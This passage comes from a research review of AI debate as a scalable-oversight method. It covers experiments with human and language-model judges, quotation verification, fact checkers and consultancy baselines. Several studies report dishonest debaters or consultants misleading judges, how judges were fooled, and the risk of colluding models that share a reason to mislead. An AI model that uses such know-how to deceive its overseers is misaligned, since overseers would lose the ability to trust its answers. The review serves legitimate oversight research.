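The researchers conclude that, with a frozen judge, the opponent works mainly as a *regulariser*, something that stops an optimiser from exploiting quirks in its target. A consultant chooses all four cells, so it can reveal any of the 58,905 possible selections, including the rare ones that fool the judge. A debater chooses only two, and the opponent can use the other two to spoil a misleading pattern. On this view, debate helps in much the same way as making the consultant choose more randomly, and the advantage disappeared with trained judges because they had fewer quirks to exploit.

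This reading fits the results well, but it may not apply far beyond them. The judges were small networks, and a judge that can't follow an exchange won't benefit from it even after training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate between language models improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

Random cells are also unusually informative in these images, which makes averaging hard to beat. If an agent's log has 10,000 lines and only one shows misconduct, four randomly chosen lines will include it once in 2,500 tries. Averaging a judge's opinion over such selections would then provide almost no information about that particular log. An opponent who can find the line in such a log might help the judge much more than in the image experiment.

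Splitting the four cells evenly between the debaters may also have made debate less accurate. A consultant can use all four to support the right class, but an honest first debater gets only two, and the opponent uses the other two to undermine that support. In the theory of feature debate, having one feature too few can be enough for a debater to lose while defending a true claim. The researchers suggest trying three cells for the first debater and one for the opponent.

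In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, the second agent can only add to what the first has revealed, which avoids a fixed split. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how simple the selection is before and after the second agent's additions. The first agent scores 2*S*₁ − *S*₂, and the second scores the negative of that. If the additions change the judge's decision, the first agent also loses four points to the second.

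Suppose the first agent's selection has a simplicity of 0.9. The second agent scores −0.9 if it adds nothing. If it adds pixels that lower the simplicity to 0.6, it scores −1.2 if the decision stays the same and 2.8 if the decision changes. The second agent therefore benefits from adding pixels only when they change the decision, and the first agent does best by revealing the simplest stable selection, meaning one where no added pixels can change the decision.

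The paper also proves that no scoring rule for a single agent can guarantee this in general. Sometimes the judge would make the same decision whatever the agent revealed. To get the simplest selection in those cases, the rule must give its highest score for revealing nothing. But then the agent can reveal nothing in every other case too, and the judge will have no information about what the agent left out.

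In a test on MNIST, one model played both parts in turn and learned to reveal an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in an image. With those pixels, the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time. At one point in training, the model removed too many pixels, including important ones. The reward for changing the judge's decision made it put pixels back, and it then learned to remove only the unnecessary ones.

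## Do quotations and fact checks let a judge match someone who has read everything?

Random sentences from a short story, unlike random cells from an image, seldom help to answer a question about it, so a judge who can't read the story needs someone to find the relevant passages.

In a standard test of this question, two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, both answers, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote, but not the rest of the story. Software checks each quotation against the text and marks exact matches, which prevents debaters from passing off invented quotations as genuine, though they can still leave out damaging sentences. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who see only the question and answers, to account for guessing, and with that of people who read the whole story, as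 an upper limit.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran this test with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). The science-fiction stories averaged 27,700 characters. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. The judge decided when to stop and lost points for every extra round. In the consultancies, a single expert could write twice as much and argued for an answer that was right half the time.

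*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. In the main tests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges were right in both studies. The last column divides the improvement from debate by the improvement from reading the story, both measured against a judge who had neither.

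| Debaters and judges | Without the story | Consultancy | Debate | With the story | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (2023) | 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4, judged by people (2023) | 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 63% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by people (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 97% |

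Some of these ceilings and floors are approximate. Michael and colleagues assumed that judges without the story would do no better than chance, which fits the near-even odds that most judges gave at the start. They estimated the 92.5% ceiling by asking debaters how often the official answer was correct. The 89% in the last row comes from an earlier study, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so their ceiling is probably higher than 89%. Debate would have closed 86% of the gap if the ceiling were 92.5%, or 70% if it were 100%.

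These shares are still large given how little text the judges saw. Debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Consultancies revealed 5.8%, yet judges were less accurate with them. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotations.

### Why judges still went wrong

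The format's small budget was not the main cause of the lost accuracy. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after debates between people, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence in the story. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind. Khan and colleagues likewise found that errors in their debates most often came from a weak case by the honest side, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. In 52% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, a dishonest consultant had the decisive passage and the judge never got them to reveal it.

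Judges were also too sure of themselves. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a judge who gives the right answer a probability of 1% loses 6.6 points. A judge who said "50%" at the outset and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges in the other three arrangements averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, even though they were right 74% to 80% of the time.

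Judges' 80% accuracy with GPT-4 as a consultant looks good only because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges in 40% of cases. An overseer who tests consultancy with a consultant that is bad at deceiving will therefore overestimate how well the method works.

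Khan and colleagues studied this by making their models more persuasive. Judges got more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants did. Accuracy fell with consultants partly because the judge, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant was wrong in half the cases, such a judge could be right at most 60% of the time. Researchers later trained a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win, and stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate.

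### How much of the work the quotations do

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. It did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Without quotations, the dishonest debater could make up a different story, and when the judge saw both, the debater could still use its arguments to explain the quotations away.

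In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that the high accuracy came more from verified quotation than from argument. They add that extra rounds didn't help on these stories, so pointing out an opponent's mistakes may have mattered little. They also doubt that overseers of very capable systems will have such a convenient tool.

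That doubt seems right for much of what a model knows, because the model learned it in training and can't cite a source. It applies less to an agent's log, because a simple program can check whether a quoted line is in the log. But the program can't check whether the line means what the debater says it means. If a debater quotes a character's boast as fact, the opponent has to quote the passage that shows it's only a boast.

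### A limited number of fact checks

A judge might do better by asking about the hidden text directly. An experiment from April 2026 tested this with three invented worlds, each described in about a page of politics and history. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and debated each of 106 questions about these worlds three times. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

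The judge was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. After reading the debate, it could ask a fact checker about a few of the debaters' assertions. The fact checker had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
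| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | – |

Giving the 70B judge two fact checks raised its errors from 6 to 30 out of 318 debates. A judge who knew how reliable the checker was and weighed its answers correctly would not do worse on average with them, so the 70B judge must have misused them. The experimenter read debates that the judge got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes.

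One source of error was a misleading "no" from the checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checker answered "no", so the honest debater appeared to have lied about the payment. Misleading "no" answers accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors.

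The other kind of error came from a true but irrelevant "yes". The judge picked a harmless statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and trusted the rest of that debater's case, which is how the broker's trick worked in the loan example. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind.

Misleading "no" answers are largely a fault of the checker's design. A checker that split the question in two, or returned the relevant sentence, would have shown that the penalty had been paid. But fixing this probably wouldn't have made two checks harmless. If the 60% applies to debates with two checks, the dishonest side would still have about 12 to 16 wins after all those errors were removed, at least twice as many as with no checks.

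The perfect record with twenty checks comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 1.9%, it would lose all 39 almost half the time. So the result suggests that enough checks undo the harm caused by allowing only a few, but it can't show that twenty are better than none.

It is also odd that a judge who knew nothing about these worlds was right 98% of the time without checks. The experiment had no condition in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so the debate may not be the reason for this accuracy. In the published example, the right answer included details such as a 60% loss in toll revenue, while the wrong one was vague. A judge could do well by favouring the more specific answer.

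### Judges who can see everything

Hiding the text leaves a judge short of evidence but still able to reason well enough with the right passage, so a debater can help just by quoting it. An overseer of a more capable AI system may have all the evidence and still be unable to work out what follows from it. We can learn little about that overseer from the experiments so far.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations across nine kinds of question, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and models of equal or lower ability as judges. On three kinds, the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see. Every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better on these with debate than with either consultancy or unaided guessing. But every judge did better when given the article itself than when judging a debate about it.

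On text questions with no hidden information, such as those in mathematics and logic, debate again beat consultancy. But judges did little better with debate than when they answered alone.

| Judge, with nothing hidden | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

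Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The judge already had all the information it needed, so another quotation would not have helped.

Newer models use criticism better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and judges whether the solution is correct. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which there is no critic and the proposer defends the answer it chose. This comparison is fairer than one in which the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

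The study scores judges by *macro-F1*, the average of their F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when giving it with the share of cases deserving it that the judge catches. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 43%.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
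|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right. Only the first three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy improved. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

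Debate succeeded in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed, so we can't tell from these five pairings which condition matters more. The capability threshold that Elasky and colleagues report can't be the judge's own skill at solving the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of its puzzles and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained nothing.

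In one example of checking, the problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes the minimum is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, yet the program would accept it. When it judged without the critic, the judge tested only the samples provided and approved the program, but it rejected the program after working through the critic's counterexample.

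In the other example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks and listed a special case for zero that the program didn't contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

A full debate was no better than a single criticism. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it gave the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairings. On code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap. An overseer with a capable judge can therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critic, at least when nobody has trained the models to exploit the judge.

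Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding information is a poor stand-in for a real difference in ability. On three collections of expert-level questions, their weak judges were right 49.2% of the time after ordinary debates. If exactly one of the two debaters' answers is right, as in the paper's theory, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Letting the two models look for where they disagreed and change their answers raised accuracy to 62.1%.

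But much of this improvement probably comes from the models correcting each other, because the judge nearly always accepts an answer once they agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable. If both had the same reason to mislead the judge, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### People who start with an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer, but overseers often do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged claims about the disease before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, which had scientific sources to quote.

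| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points, but the difference between debate and consultancy was significant only for the mainstream group. Consultancy did harm by talking people out of correct beliefs. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person kept it only about half the time. These judges lacked both sources and neutrality, so the study doesn't separate the value of the evidence from the value of hearing both sides.

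Rahman and colleagues also measured whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the average squared error of their stated probabilities. The error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), hid no text from the judges. In five experiments, it tested 507 people on little-known technologies, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not change significantly in the consultancy group (51.3% to 48.8%).

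The debate group started below chance, so even people who picked at random the second time would have improved by almost nine points. The final accuracies of the two groups differ by about nine points, which could easily be luck with roughly 100 people in each experiment. The result therefore supports debate less strongly than the rise of 16 points suggests. Weighted voting by several people did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

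Debate had mixed effects on language models judging the same questions. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues doubt that an AI judge can simply replace a person. Rahman and colleagues were more hopeful, because in their study of COVID-19 claims, AI judges given human-like profiles and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

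Looking things up doesn't necessarily protect people from a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

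The people with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research. After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict it.

Finding no error is evidence that an answer is right only if the search would have turned up an error had there been one. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing, confidence in GPT-4's answer should rise only from 75% to 81%. It would be stronger evidence if an informed opponent raised no objection. Recchia and colleagues tested only a weak version of this, in a preliminary study with an older model.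 People who read one argument for each answer and chatted with the model were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every method of oversight with a consultant that argues for its own best answer. They knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model had done better than they would with such a consultant. In both the COVID-19 study and the study of little-known technologies, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always trusted it would have been wrong half the time. If a model is right 95% of the time, people who always trust it will also be right 95% of the time. To improve on that, a debate would have to help them catch the 5% that are wrong without persuading them to reject correct answers.
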